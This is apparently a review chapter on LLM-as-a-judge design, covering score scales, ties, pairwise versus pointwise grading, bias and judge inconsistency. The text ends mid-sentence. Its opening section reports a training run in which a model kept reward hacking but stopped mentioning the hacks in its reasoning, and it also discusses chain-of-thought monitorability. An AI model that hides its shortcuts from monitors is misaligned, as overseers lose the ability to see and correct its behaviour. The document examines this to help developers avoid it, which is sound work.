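A developer might be tempted to have a judge penalise written reasoning that reveals a shortcut. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google did this by accident, because a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that gives the details.

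Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who read only the reasoning might have thought that hacking was declining.

Suppose the run began with 100 hacks and the 26% rise applies to the number of hacks. Unmentioned hacks would then have risen from about 11 to about 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen from about 89 to about 80. Most of the change would be in how often the model disclosed its hacks.

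Mentions of hacking dropped because a policy can avoid the penalty by leaving the shortcut out of its reasoning and still keep the reward the shortcut earns. Giving up the shortcut would also avoid the penalty, but the policy would lose that reward. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The run was small and not part of any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

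The same risk arises whenever a judge grades an explanation. The judge has only the text to go on, so it rewards explanations that look honest and careful, whether or not they describe how the model reached its answer. If it marks down a tutor model's explanation for admitting a guess, the model may learn to hide its guesses. A judge rewarded for rationales that sound fair may likewise learn to leave out the label that influenced its verdict. Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded a judge for giving experts' reasons, which can make it more accurate but doesn't guarantee faithful rationales.

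It is therefore safer to reward the model for its answer or actions and use its reasoning only for monitoring. When the explanation is the product, as in tutoring, a judge can check the explanation's claims against the answer and other evidence, and avoid penalising admissions of doubt or error.

Rewarding reasoning can help if the reward has a different target. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that carries information about their output, without using a monitor or labels. They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them through training against a monitor. Monitoring improved in all three. However, reasoning that predicts an output well could still leave out some of what influenced that output.

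Leaving a model's reasoning out of the reward may not keep the reasoning informative either. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning, and they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. A developer can at least avoid repeating Google's accident by checking before training which text reaches the judge.

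## How much can a score, a comparison or a label express?

Suppose a model writes four answers to one question, with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and the user sees the one a judge scores highest. If the judge gives all four the same score, the choice has to be random, and the quality of the chosen answer will be 0.74 on average. A judge that could tell the answers apart would have selected the one with a quality of 0.90.

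This example comes from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), which studies *best-of-n selection*. In this method, a model writes several answers and a judge picks one. Picking an answer to each question demands more of a judge than ranking whole models does, because errors on individual questions don't average out over hundreds of questions.

### Ties and bunched scores

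Landesberg had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The scale ran from 0 to 100. The answers came from two Llama models and were similar in quality, and each had a reference score supplied with the dataset. The main measure is how much of the possible improvement the judge's picks achieve:

captured gain = (judge's picks − random picks) / (best answers − random picks)

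Each term is an average reference score. Picking at random captures 0% and always picking the best answer captures 100%. GPT-5 captured 21.0%.

Ties account for much of the shortfall. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 available scores and gave equal scores to 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt. The reference scores tied on only 16% of pairs. On pairs where neither set of scores tied, GPT-5 scored the better answer higher 68% of the time, so it had some ability to tell the answers apart.

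Other judges' scores also cluster, usually near the top of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges rate answers one at a time. The answers came from pairs in which GPT-4 had preferred one to the other. Some judges gave even the rejected answers an average of 7 to 8 out of 10. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B on two scales.

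| Scale | Preferred answer scored higher | Tie | Preferred answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |

The wider scale removed about a third of the ties, or 15 percentage points of all pairs. About 11 of those points went to the preferred answer and 4 to the other one, so some of the new distinctions were wrong, and some were probably noise. When Girrbach and colleagues sampled each rating ten times, even the most consistent judges gave their most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time. Reading the score from the judge's token probabilities, as *G-Eval* does, avoids both the ties and the variation between samples.

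Scoring in whole numbers is one cause of ties. In *IdeaReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of research ideas, judges limited to whole numbers often tied on more than 40% to 60% of pairs, while reward models that output decimals tied far less. How much of the scale gets used also depends on the judge. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had several judges score research-level mathematics from 1 to 10. The Qwen judges' scores clustered near 10, while OpenAI's gpt-oss judges used most of the scale.

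### Why overall correlation misleads

GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, a level many developers would accept. But a judge with such a correlation can still make bad choices. In an invented example, a judge scores two answers to an easy question and two to a hard one.

| | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question, answer A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Easy question, answer B | 0.8 | 0.9 |
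| Hard question, answer C | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Hard question, answer D | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The correlation over all four answers is 0.95, yet the judge picks the worse answer to each question. The high correlation comes entirely from the difference in scores between the two questions, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same question.

To remove that gap, Landesberg subtracts each prompt's average score from the scores of its answers and correlates the remainders. This *within-prompt correlation* was only 0.27 for GPT-5. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference scores and 74% of the variation in GPT-5's. Much of the 0.47 correlation therefore reflects agreement about which prompts had generally poor answers.

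The choice of test answers can inflate the overall correlation further. The dataset also contains one deliberately unhelpful answer per prompt, which the main analysis leaves out. Including it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and the captured gain from 21.0% to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at choosing between similar answers. A developer who tests a judge on a mixture of good and terrible answers could easily mistake the higher figures for its performance in use.

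Adjusting the scores afterwards doesn't help with selection either. Landesberg fitted a curve that converts each judge's scores into expected reference scores while keeping their order. On average across five judges, this raised the overall correlation by about 23% but left the captured gain almost unchanged, because the conversion can't separate answers the judge had scored equally.

The same five judges scored answers to a shared sample of 500 prompts:

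| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Captured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Overall correlation exceeded within-prompt correlation for every judge. It still ranked the judges correctly here, so it can help in choosing between judges tested on the same answers. It doesn't measure how much a judge will improve the selection. Landesberg estimates that, on data like these, capturing half of the possible gain requires a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42, and three-quarters requires 0.76.

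Four answers sampled from a single model may be even harder to tell apart. In a pilot that used such answers, GPT-4.1 mini had an overall correlation of 0.70 and captured 2.2% of the gain. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so the 2.2% figure could be far off.

For ranking whole models over many prompts, Landesberg accepts overall agreement as a suitable measure.

### Comparing instead of scoring

A judge that gives two answers the same score may still prefer one when it sees them together. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs of answers that GPT-5 had already scored separately. GPT-5 then saw both answers in each pair and replied A, B or tie.

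| | Ties | Correct, counting a tie as half | Captured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 of these pairs, GPT-5 had scored both answers equally although their reference scores differed. When it compared the answers directly, it chose one in nearly all of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. It could evidently detect differences that its scores did not show. The 7,000 pairs include 500 with a deliberately bad answer, which raises both captured gains somewhat.

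Repeating the scores recovered much less. On a separate sample of 500 prompts, answers tied for the top score 99% of the time. Averaging five scores per answer cut that to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so most of the newly broken ties must have gone to an answer that was no better. Rescoring only the top two answers when their scores were close achieved most of this small gain, reaching 51.0% with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

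*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) found that comparison worked better than scoring in a very different task. Two Gemini 3.5 Flash judges read descriptions of how a simulated lunar landing continued from a given moment, and the simulator's own reward determined the correct order. When the judges scored the descriptions from 0 to 10, 47% to 50% of pairs tied.

| Judge | Separate scores | Direct comparison | Ranking a whole group |
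|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 65.2% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 66.0% | 65.7% |

These figures are accuracies, with a tie counted as half correct. When scoring, the stronger judge was slightly less accurate than the weaker one because it gave many descriptions the same extreme scores, with a 9 for 731 of the 2,046 and a 0 for another 274. Its rankings almost never tied. Ranking also needs only one call for a whole group, far fewer than comparing every pair. When two flights had nearly the same outcome, accuracy was close to chance in every format.

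All three accuracies are low partly because they were measured against the simulator's landing bonus, which some landers didn't get even though they were standing still on the pad with their engines firing slightly. The judges reasonably counted those as landed.

Comparison lost its advantage in Landesberg's stricter tests with four answers per prompt. The judge compared all six possible pairs, and the answer that did best overall became the pick.

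| Judge | Prompts | Gain captured by scores | Gain captured by six comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The comparisons also used at least twice as many tokens. An earlier test had the opposite result, with the captured gain rising from 20.7% to 51.3%. It also had four answers per prompt, but it used whatever comparisons were already available, and almost none of its prompts had all six possible comparisons. The strict tests are therefore better designed, though much smaller.

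It isn't clear why comparison lost. GPT-5's scores captured 79.8% of the gain here but only 21.0% in the main benchmark, so the two tests must differ in more than format. GPT-5 had less to gain from comparing because its scores were already good, but that doesn't explain the result for GPT-4.1 mini, whose scores were poor and whose comparisons did even worse. The safest reading is that comparison helps a judge choose between two answers, and that anyone choosing among more should test it on their own task first. A judge's comparisons can also contradict one another or respond to irrelevant features, and a count of ties would not reveal either problem.

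### How many levels does a 0–100 scale have?

Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, measured how much of each format judges use. Three judges graded the same 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts in five formats:

- accept or reject
- a rating from 1 to 5
- a score from 0 to 100
- a comparison with one fixed answer to the same prompt, called the anchor
- a tournament, in which the judge compares every pair of answers to a prompt once

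Counting the different scores that a judge gives would overstate its resolution, because a score it used once would count as much as one it used thousands of times. Gondara and colleagues therefore calculate the number of *effective levels*:

effective levels = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

Each p is the share of answers that got a particular score, and the sum in brackets is the chance that two randomly chosen answers tie. If a judge gives 80 to half of the answers, 70 to a quarter and 90 to a quarter, the sum is 0.375 and the scale has 2.7 effective levels, compared with 3 if the judge used the three scores equally often.

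The table gives the range across the three judges. The last column is the share of prompts for which the top-scored answer was also GPT-4's top choice, or tied for it. Picking an answer at random would achieve this for 36% of prompts.

| Format | Effective levels | Prompts with a tied top score | Top answer matches GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% | 48–51% |
| 1–5 | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% | 48–58% |
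| 0–100 | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% | 54–62% |
| Fixed anchor | 2.7–3.9 | 23–67% | 40–53% |
| Tournament | 13.8–27.7 | 4–10% | 38–54% |

A second formula, which gives rare scores more weight, puts the 0–100 scale at 9 to 12 levels. By either measure, the 0–100 scale has two to three times the resolution of a 1–5 scale, although it offers twenty times as many numbers. The judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values, and between 75% and 99.6% of their scores were multiples of five. Four values (85, 75, 45 and 65) made up 70% of the scores from one judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

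When judges could only accept or reject each answer, the program had to break ties at random for more than three-quarters of the prompts. The tournament had very few ties, but its picks agreed with GPT-4's less often than picks based on 0–100 scores did. Each pair appeared in only one order, and the judges favoured one position. Nemotron 3 Nano chose the first of four listed answers 67.5% of the time. A format can therefore produce many distinct scores that carry little information about quality.

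Format accounted for 97% of the variation in tie rates in this study, while the judge accounted for less than 1%. Three judges are too few to establish a general rule, and the contrast between Qwen and gpt-oss on mathematics suggests that some judges differ a lot.

### A correlation that flatters coarse labels

Some common statistics hide the cost of ties. *Kendall's tau* measures how well two rankings agree by counting pairs. The version called tau-a is

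tau-a = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Suppose the true order is a, b, c and a judge accepts a and b but rejects c. It ranks a and b above c and leaves them tied with each other, so it orders two of the three pairs correctly and tau-a is 2/3. Tau-b divides by a smaller number when there are ties, here √(3 × 2) ≈ 2.45 instead of 3, which gives 0.82. The program would still pick the best answer only half the time.

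For DeepSeek, the accept-or-reject format ranked best of the five formats on tau-b (0.55, against 0.52 for 0–100 scores) but last on tau-a (0.22 against 0.38). Gondara and colleagues recommend using tau-a, or the share of correct top picks, to test a judge that will select answers.

### Did the better format produce better models?

Gondara and colleagues then used DeepSeek's grades to select training data. They fine-tuned 66 copies of a small Qwen model on different selections, and four other judges compared the results on 300 new prompts. Selecting by grade often worked better than selecting at random. When they kept half of the prompts, models trained on data selected with 1–5 ratings won 5 to 11 more of every 100 comparisons than those trained on a random selection, depending on the evaluating judge.

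No format beat another under more than one of the four evaluating judges, even though the formats led to different selections of data. When the selection kept a tenth of the prompts, two formats' selections shared on average only 2% of their combined examples. Gondara and colleagues suggest that many different selections from this pool were good enough.

The experiment was too small to show that the formats are equally good, because it could reliably detect only differences of about 3 to 5 wins in 100 or more. Models trained on accept-or-reject data did worse than those trained on 1–5 data in all 12 comparisons, usually by less than that. The results are compatible with accept-or-reject data being slightly worse, and Gondara and colleagues advise against using it for this purpose.

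All of these figures apply to printed verdicts, not to scores read from token probabilities.

### Is there a best scale?

Recent studies disagree on this. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six models rate 150 items on three scales. They measured agreement between average human ratings and average model ratings with the intraclass correlation, which, unlike ordinary correlation, falls when one group scores consistently higher than the other.

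| Scale | Agreement between people and models | Reliability of the human ratings | Reliability of the model ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.957 | 0.944 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.941 | 0.950 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.953 | 0.947 |

The paper recommends 0–5, but its lead over 0–100 is small for a test of 150 items. The weak result for 0–10 may not be due to the models, since the human ratings were least reliable on that scale and the model ratings most reliable. The best scale also depended on the task. It was 0–10 for MT-Bench and 0–100 for judging how similar two sentences are, but each task had only 25 items. Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so a rater could give 3.7 out of 5. The experiment therefore tests the range of numbers and provides little evidence about how many levels a scale should have.

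*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that judges of dialogue became modestly more reliable when the scale went from three points to five, with no consistent further gain at seven.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* offers slight evidence that finer scales bring models' ratings closer to human ones. Ten recent models rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences on four scales, and the researchers converted all ratings to a range of 1 to 7. The average distance from human ratings was 0.44 points for the two finer scales (0–1 with decimals and 0–100) and 0.55 for the two coarser ones (1–7 and −3 to 3).

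Part of that gap comes from the scale that runs from −3 to 3, on which judges rated sentences as more toxic than people did, by 0.31 points on average. The researchers think this is because a zero in the middle suggests "neutral", when the midpoint was supposed to mean moderately toxic. Changing the scale alone could shift a toxicity judge's average by up to 0.93 points, but with the −3 to 3 scale excluded, the typical shift was only 0.07. The choice among ordinary scales seems to matter less than whether the judge interprets the numbers as intended.

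### Scales with awkward limits

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5 mini grade the same answers on a 0–5 scale and twelve others, including 0 to 1000, −5 to 2 and 0.74 to 1.48. They kept the rest of the prompt unchanged and converted every score to a range of 0 to 100. On the twelve other scales, 14.2% of the grades differed from the 0–5 grade by more than 10 points. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between calls.

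The position of the upper limit had a much larger effect. On a scale from 6.0 to 7.0, 16% of grades differed by more than 10 points from those on a 0–100 scale, compared with 81.5% on an equally wide scale from 6.2 to 7.2. GPT-5 mini gave the top score in 79% of its gradings on the 0–5 scale, but its most common score on the 6.2–7.2 scale was 7.0, apparently because it treated the round number as full marks. The conversion turned that score into (7.0 − 6.2) / (7.2 − 6.2) = 0.8, or 80 out of 100.

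A drop from 100 to 80 would matter a lot to a developer whose pass mark is 90, or to one comparing averages from two studies that used different scales.

Telling the judge to give the maximum grade to a fully correct or excellent answer helped most where correctness was clear. When mathematics problems were graded on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the instruction reduced the share of grades that differed greatly from those on the 0–5 scale from 65% to 3%. On Arena-Hard's open-ended requests, the share fell only from 97% to 72%, perhaps because it is less clear which answers deserve full marks.

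Stronger judges were generally more consistent across scales. Between the 0–5 and 0.74–1.48 scales, GPT-5.4 changed 13% of its grades by more than 10 points, while Llama 3.1 8B changed 99%. There were exceptions, such as Qwen3 8B, which was more consistent than Qwen3 32B. Few developers would choose limits like 6.2 and 7.2, but Kim and colleagues show that even a sensible scale works better when the prompt says what earns the top score.

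### What pass or fail leaves out

A pass/fail label shows which side of a cutoff the judge's underlying score for an answer fell on. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, works out which changes such labels can never show. Suppose the cutoff is 0.6 and training doubles every answer's distance from it. An answer at 0.5 moves to 0.4 and still fails, while one at 0.7 moves to 0.8 and still passes. The labels stay the same even though the policy's bad answers have gotten worse.

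The same thing is true of whole distributions. If the scores follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the share of answers that pass depends only on

(μ − cutoff) / σ

Doubling both μ − cutoff and σ doesn't change this ratio, so the pass rate stays the same. A middle grade adds a second cutoff and a second ratio, and the two ratios together determine μ and σ. In the example, if partial credit starts at 0.45, the first answer drops from partial credit to none, which makes the change visible. Under the bell-curve assumption, three grades are enough to detect every stretch of this kind, and adding a fourth doesn't help.

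Cole checked this with a judge that marked answers to mathematics and science problems on seven criteria as not met, partly met or fully met (0, 0.5 or 1). Cole stretched the fitted scores on one criterion at a time, which gave 14 cases. All 14 changed the three-grade results, but none changed the pass/fail results. When the scores were stretched by a factor of 1.5, a statistical test on 1,024 answers detected the change at least 96.5% of the time. This is a best case because the test was given both true distributions, which a developer would have to estimate.

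Cole constructed these stretches and did not find any that arose naturally in training, so it is unknown how often the blind spot matters in practice. The underlying statistical model also failed on a third set of tasks, medical conversations. Still, a judge that already gives three grades costs no more to run than one that gives two, and merging the lower two grades loses information.

More grades can't always show whether a policy has improved. If a policy learns a style that makes it seem more competent on every criterion at once, its scores may rise exactly as they would after a real improvement. Cole constructed two policies that had identical grade distributions but differed by 18 percentage points in predicted accuracy. Only outside evidence, such as checking the answers against a key, can distinguish such policies.

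### Where pass or fail is enough

Two grades are enough when a judge only has to decide whether a final answer matches a reference, since it either does or doesn't. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, the ten models also did this for answers to 600 very hard exam questions. They were right 96.5% of the time on average, and no combination of model, prompt and reasoning effort fell below 92.7%. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the correct labels for 553 of the questions were the judges' own near-unanimous verdicts.

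Labels also work better for averages than for single choices. A model that passes 412 of 600 questions has a finely graded result, even though each verdict has only two values. Averaging avoids the random choices between passing answers that spoil best-of-n selection.

Judges with similar accuracy can still differ in how readily they accept an answer. Wrong answers that the judges accepted made up 81% of their errors with the shortest prompt and 52% with the longest and most detailed one, though accuracy was almost the same. The choice of model mattered even more. On questions where nearly all the judges agreed, GPT-5.5 erred only by rejecting correct answers, and Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong ones.

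## Which grading format is easiest to sway?

A judge that compares two answers side by side can detect differences that it misses when scoring each answer separately. Some of those differences, such as a more confident tone, should not count, so side-by-side comparison may also be easier to sway than separate scoring.

### Rewriting the losing answer

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested which format is easier to sway, using answers from MT-Bench. They recorded which of two answers a judge preferred when it either compared them directly or scored each from 1 to 7. Another model then rewrote the less preferred answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, under instructions not to change the facts or correct mistakes. The judge graded the pair again, and the researchers counted a preference as flipped if the judge now favoured the rewritten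 answer.

In a second test, a program confirmed that both answers followed the same three formatting instructions, such as a set number of paragraphs. The judge was supposed to consider only those instructions, so the right verdict was a tie.

| Judge | Flipped: comparisons | Flipped: scores | Equal answers tied: comparisons | Equal answers tied: scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
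| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

On average, about 35% of preferences flipped in comparisons and 9% in pointwise scoring. The three tones had almost identical effects, and larger judges were no more resistant than smaller ones. Making the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive raised those models sharply on a leaderboard based on comparisons and moved them less on one based on scores.

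The flip rates may overstate the effect of tone. MT-Bench's questions are open-ended, so a more confident or politer answer may sometimes be more helpful. The study also had no control in which a model reworded the answer neutrally, so some preferences might have flipped after any rewrite. The formatting test avoids the first problem, because an answer's tone doesn't affect how many paragraphs it has.

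### Robust or only insensitive?

Pointwise scores may flip less because a judge ignores tone when it grades an answer alone, or because the scores are too coarse to show a small effect. Suppose a judge would give two answers 5.8 and 6.1 if it could use decimals, and rewriting the first in an assertive tone adds 0.4 points. If the judge must use whole numbers, both answers get a 6 before and after the rewrite. In a comparison, its preference switches from the second answer to the first. The tone affects the judge equally in both formats, but rounding hides the effect in the scores. Rounding would also hide a real improvement worth 0.4 points.

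One part of the study suggests that scores really are harder to sway than comparisons. Two judges graded an answer that followed all three formatting instructions and another that broke one, two or three of them. When the researchers made the worse answer assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if it broke only one or two instructions. Scores were fine-grained enough to reflect a broken instruction, but the tone hardly affected them, and they stayed about as accurate as before.

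Other evidence suggests that pointwise scoring is insensitive to differences in quality. Tripathi and colleagues' pointwise ranking was steady but probably not accurate, since it placed GPT-4 among the low-ranked models, along with the far weaker LLaMA-13B. In Landesberg's experiment, GPT-5 often gave equal scores to answers of different quality but chose the better one when it compared them.

Judges of recorded speech show the same pattern. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) made clips 6 decibels louder and changed nothing else. All five judges that could compare clips favoured the louder version, by 58% to 42% on average with ties split evenly. One of them, SQ-LLM, gave both versions identical pointwise scores. But the emotion in the speaker's voice significantly changed the pointwise scores of four of the five judges that gave scores, with or without reasons.

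Two sets of answer pairs are needed to distinguish a robust judge from an insensitive one. In one set, the answers have the same content and differ only in presentation, so the judge should declare a tie. In the other, people have confirmed that one answer is moderately better, so the judge should choose it. A robust judge does both, while an insensitive one declares ties in both sets.

In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) built a test of this kind around citations (this is not the Zhao group that studied empty replies). With an ordinary comparison prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citation-style labels in 85.8% of pairs whose answers had the same content, so newer judges still react to presentation. Stricter instructions to ignore citations stopped judges from choosing worse answers because of them. But these instructions also led judges to declare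 ties on pairs in which one answer left out necessary supporting evidence or reasoning. Two people had independently preferred the complete answer in 91 of those 100 pairs.

The judges still chose right answers over wrong ones at least 93% of the time, so a test with only clear errors would have missed the loss. A two-call procedure, which removed the citation formatting from both answers in the first call and compared what was left in the second, avoided most of the loss. This experiment covers only comparisons. Running the same pairs through pointwise scoring would show how much of pointwise scoring's steadiness is robustness.

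### Assessing each answer alone first

An earlier study, *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024), found that comparing two answers can make judges more superficial. It used 319 adversarial pairs, in which one answer follows the instruction and the other only looks better, and 1,131 ordinary pairs from MT-Bench. The table shows how often the judges agreed with people. PREPAIR is the researchers' proposed fix.

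| Judge | Adversarial: scores | Adversarial: comparison | Adversarial: PREPAIR | Ordinary: scores | Ordinary: comparison | Ordinary: PREPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% | 51.6% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 61.7% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% | 54.6% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% | 52.3% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

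Pairwise comparison did worse than scoring on the adversarial pairs and better on the ordinary ones. On adversarial pairs, the gap shrank from 16 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 for GPT-4o, so it may matter less for strong judges. Ties probably inflate comparison's advantage on ordinary pairs, because the researchers used the printed scores there but probability-weighted scores on the adversarial pairs.

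The researchers also read the judge's explanations for 100 wrong choices on adversarial pairs. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the fault in the worse answer but still chose that answer. It gave the fault too little weight when the worse answer was more attractive than the plain one beside it.

With PREPAIR, the judge first analyses each answer in a separate call, without seeing the other, and then compares the two using both analyses. The benefit seems to come from keeping the answers apart. When GPT-3.5 Turbo analysed each answer within a single call, its accuracy on adversarial pairs rose only to 37.6%, compared with 54.2% for PREPAIR. GPT-4o gained almost nothing from PREPAIR. The method needs an extra call per answer, but a judge can reuse each analysis in later comparisons.

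### Unstable choices between similar answers

When two answers are close in quality, a judge's verdict can change even if the answers don't. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) took 29 questions and, for each one, had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compare the same two answers 50 times and score each answer 50 times. The answers were deliberately similar, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10.

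On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its own majority verdict on the same pair. Verdicts were almost constant on 14 questions, but on the other 15 an average of 23.6% went against the majority. The mean scores of the two answers typically differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan concludes that comparisons can produce a clear winner even when the scores give little evidence of a difference.

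A judge can reasonably waver between nearly equal answers, but a single verdict of "A" looks the same whether the judge would repeat it 50 times out of 50 or only 26. Single scores are also unstable. They typically vary by about 0.6 points between runs, which is more than the average gap between the two answers.

Repeating the comparison and taking the majority verdict makes the result more stable. On average, a majority of 11 votes had a 95% chance of matching the 50-vote majority, but on the unstable questions even 15 votes reached only 90%. Making the judges always choose the most likely token cut their average rates of minority verdicts to 2.8% and 7.9%. Part of the original instability probably came from position bias, because the order of the answers varied between runs. The study tested two small judges from one company, and its closely matched answers make the problem look worse than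 it would on ordinary pairs.

Repetition can't remove a consistent bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen judges and found that several favoured more elaborate answers, although the strongest judges were nearly neutral. With the biased judges, more comparisons did not improve the choice of the best items, because the ranking settled on the wrong ones. Norman and colleagues found two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that almost always repeated their verdicts but had a strong position bias.

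Giving a judge a tie option doesn't guarantee that it will use it correctly. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), where judges compared passages for a search query, Gemma declared ties in 43.7% of cases and chose the worse passage in only 5.9%. Human labelers had rated one passage in each pair as better, so the ties were missed differences. How readily a judge declares a tie evidently depends on the task and the prompt.

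### Two ways a judge can contradict itself

The example below adapts one from *TAME* (2026), a paper on systems that improve their own output. The criteria and the ten-point scale are invented.

| Answer | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 9 | 6 |

Suppose a judge rates three answers, A, B and C, on accuracy, completeness and clarity. If it scores each answer by its average across the criteria, all three get a 6. If it instead compares them in pairs and prefers the answer that is better on more criteria, B beats A on completeness and clarity, C beats B on accuracy and clarity, and A beats C on accuracy and completeness.

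Both contradictions that *TrustJudge* defines occur in this example. In a *score-comparison inconsistency*, the judge's scores conflict with its comparison. The judge may pick a winner between answers with equal scores, as here, favour the answer with the lower score, or declare a tie when the scores differ. In a *transitivity inconsistency*, the comparisons don't fit any ranking, as when A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

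The second definition also covers cases with ties, such as when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. This pattern isn't necessarily a mistake, because two differences that are each too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

*TrustJudge* measured both rates on answers to MT-Bench and Arena-Hard questions. Each cell shows the rate with the usual method, then with the paper's fix.

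| Judge | Pairs with a score-comparison inconsistency | Sets of five answers with a transitivity inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% → 29.2% | 54.7% → 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% → 23.8% | 37.0% → 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% → 14.9% | 15.2% → 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% → 22.6% | 24.3% → 6.0% |

The rates in the last column are high partly because five answers contain ten groups of three, and a set counts as inconsistent if even one group is. If groups failed independently, GPT-4o's 24.3% would mean that just under 3% of groups were inconsistent. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, reports circles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. It counts only true circles, so its rates aren't comparable with those in the table.

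For scores, the remedy is to ask for a rating on a 100-point scale and use the expected score. For comparisons, the judge sees the pair in both orders, and a program adds each outcome's probabilities across the two orders. Suppose the judge gives A 0.60, B 0.30 and a tie 0.10 in one order, and A 0.35, B 0.45 and a tie 0.20 in the other. The usual method records a tie because the two verdicts conflict. Adding the probabilities gives 0.95 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.30 for a tie, so the verdict is A.

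The remedy improves consistency much more than accuracy. GPT-4o's exact agreement with the human-checked comparisons rose only from 78.7% to 81.5%. Most of the transitivity problems involved ties, and the usual method records a tie whenever the judge gives different verdicts in the two orders. Replacing those ties with a winner removes many contradictions, whether or not the winner is the better answer. The same caution applies to *FairJudge*, which trains a judge with rewards for making its scores and comparisons agree.

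Circles can have several causes. The judge in the example applies one fixed rule, so its circle isn't due to chance. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a model may switch between rankings that are each coherent, such as by favoring brevity in one call and completeness in another. Together, those choices can form a circle. Earlier work cited in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) found more of these inconsistencies among items of similar quality.

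A circle can make a leaderboard depend on which model serves as the baseline. In the example, B looks better than A, but C looks worse than A if A is the baseline. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) cites evidence of this problem on AlpacaEval and a proposal to compare many pairs and combine the results with the *Bradley–Terry model*. That model gives each competitor a strength *s* and assumes that

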